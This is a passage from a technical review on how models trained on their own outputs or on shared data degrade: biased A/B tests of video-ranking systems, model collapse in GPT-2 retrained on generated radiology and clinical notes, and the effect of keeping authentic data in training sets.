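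Si measured the bias in simulated tests with 1.28 million users each. Each test compared two settings for ranking short and long videos, and Si repeated it 100 times for each way of handling the training data. Si also ran tests in which both groups had the same setting, so any difference significant at the nominal 5% level was a false alarm. The table gives the results for the share of short videos.

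| Training data | Bias | Standard deviation between tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.018 | 0.002 | 4% |
| Separate for each group | −0.003 | 0.015 | 94% |
| Weighted by likely group | 0.002 | 0.004 | 45% |
| No retraining during the test | 0.011 | 0.001 | 6% |

Separate training data removed most of the bias but made the ordinary significance test useless. When a model trains on half the data, its chance errors grow and affect all its users at once. The test treats users as independent, so it estimated a standard error of 0.001 when results varied by 0.015. An organisation that separates its training data should therefore train several models per group and measure the variation between them.

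*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* notes two other limits of separation. Losing training data matters most when a group has few users, and users in one group may still see posts that friends in the other group have liked.

*BAFF* (2026) proposes a way to measure this interference in a live system that bids for advertising space. For two days, a reference model handles all traffic, so that its training data contain no records from other models. Two models then share the traffic for two days and produce a mixed dataset. Finally, the researchers compare five models over three days, giving each a fifth of the traffic and stopping all training to prevent new interference. They kept the periods short to limit the risk to the business, so the test would probably miss slow changes in users or advertisers.

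### Models retrained on AI-written medical notes

The value of untouched test data is clearest when a model's training set consists of its own output. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on radiology reports written by doctors and had it generate an equal number of new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the generated reports alone, and repeated the process for four generations. Each generation started from the same original model, so only the training data could cause a decline.

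Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. In an experiment with 5,000 reports per generation, the last model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output and 211.5 on authentic reports, compared with about 5.4 on authentic reports for the first model. A hospital that tested the last model only on generated reports would conclude it was almost perfect.

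He and colleagues infer that ordinary monitoring would show improvement while the model got worse, but they did not run a hospital's monitoring system to test this. Their figures do support a very large gap. The perplexity on generated text is uncertain, because they describe the gap as 196-fold in one place and 140-fold in another, and the smaller figure would imply a perplexity of about 1.5 instead of 1.08. Both values are far below 211.5, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

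The decline was similar on a second dataset of 790 clinical notes. Perplexity on authentic text rose from 17 to 787 over four generations, and the number of distinct medical terms in the notes fell from 656 to 222.

Vocabulary was a less reliable warning sign. In the radiology reports, it shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. When the researchers used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, to write notes about glaucoma patients, the vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. A hospital that monitored only vocabulary size would have thought the notes were becoming richer.

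Using real images did not prevent the decline either. Another model wrote reports on real chest X-rays but was trained on the previous generation's reports. The share of its reports that declared "no acute findings" despite serious disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Some of the detailed results need caution, however. According to He and colleagues, 95.2% of the last generation's reports called the image normal and 95.2% identified a collapsed lung, which cannot both be right.

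Doctors' judgement provided a check that was independent of the models. Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were acceptable, without knowing which generation of the model had written each one. They had to change 57% of the text from the model trained on authentic summaries and 88% of the text from the last two generations.

Old authentic notes were a sufficient test for this experiment because medicine did not change between generations. A working hospital would also need new notes that clinicians wrote without AI. Otherwise, it could mistake new treatments and diseases for a decline in the model.

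*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) offers evidence on what such notes would have to exclude. When the researchers inserted AI-written summaries into patient records, other models summarized those records worse than when the inserted text was copied from human notes. Having an AI rephrase the copied notes did no measurable extra harm. The harm therefore came from the content the AI generated, not its style. The experiment only tested models reading the records, so rephrased notes could still affect a model trained on them.

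### Keeping real data in the training set

He and colleagues also tested whether authentic reports could stop the decline. They kept each training set at 5,000 reports and varied the share that were authentic.

| Authentic share | Perplexity on authentic reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

Making a quarter of the data authentic produced most of the gain, although the researchers recommend a share of at least 50 to 75%. At one quarter, perplexity was low, but the model's own reports had a vocabulary of only 43 words. Selecting the most realistic generated reports and the most unusual authentic ones raised the vocabulary to 93 words but left perplexity almost unchanged. Without authentic data, increasing the number of generated reports to 25,000 by the last generation raised the vocabulary from 62 words to 84, but also raised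 perplexity on authentic reports from 211.5 to 346.6.

This decline is called model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that a small language model deteriorated only slightly if every generation kept a tenth of the original training data. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that it matters whether new synthetic data replace the old data or are added to them.

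Estimating an average shows why. Suppose the first model estimates it from n real values, and let v be the variance of its error. The model then generates n new values around its estimate. If each generation trains only on the latest values, it adds a new error of the same size, so after k generations the variance is kv. If the developers keep all earlier data, the latest batch is only 1/k of the total, and the variance is

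v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) < 1.65v.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for linear regression that error keeps growing when each model's synthetic data replace the earlier data, but stays bounded when they are added to it, even though the real data become a tiny share of the whole. They observed a similar contrast in small language models.

The argument assumes that errors vary at random. Suppose each generated batch is also too high by δ on average. If each batch replaces the earlier data, the bias after 100 generations is 99δ. If the developers keep all earlier data, the bias is about 4.2δ, but it still grows without limit. Taori and Hashimoto's bound implies that limiting this kind of error requires new human data in every round.

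A model trained on retained data also lags behind changes in behavior. If unexposed customers used to spend 10 euros and now spend 12, a training set drawn equally from both periods averages 11. Developers can avoid this lag by continuing to collect new unexposed data. They also have to reserve some of these data for testing, because a model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones.
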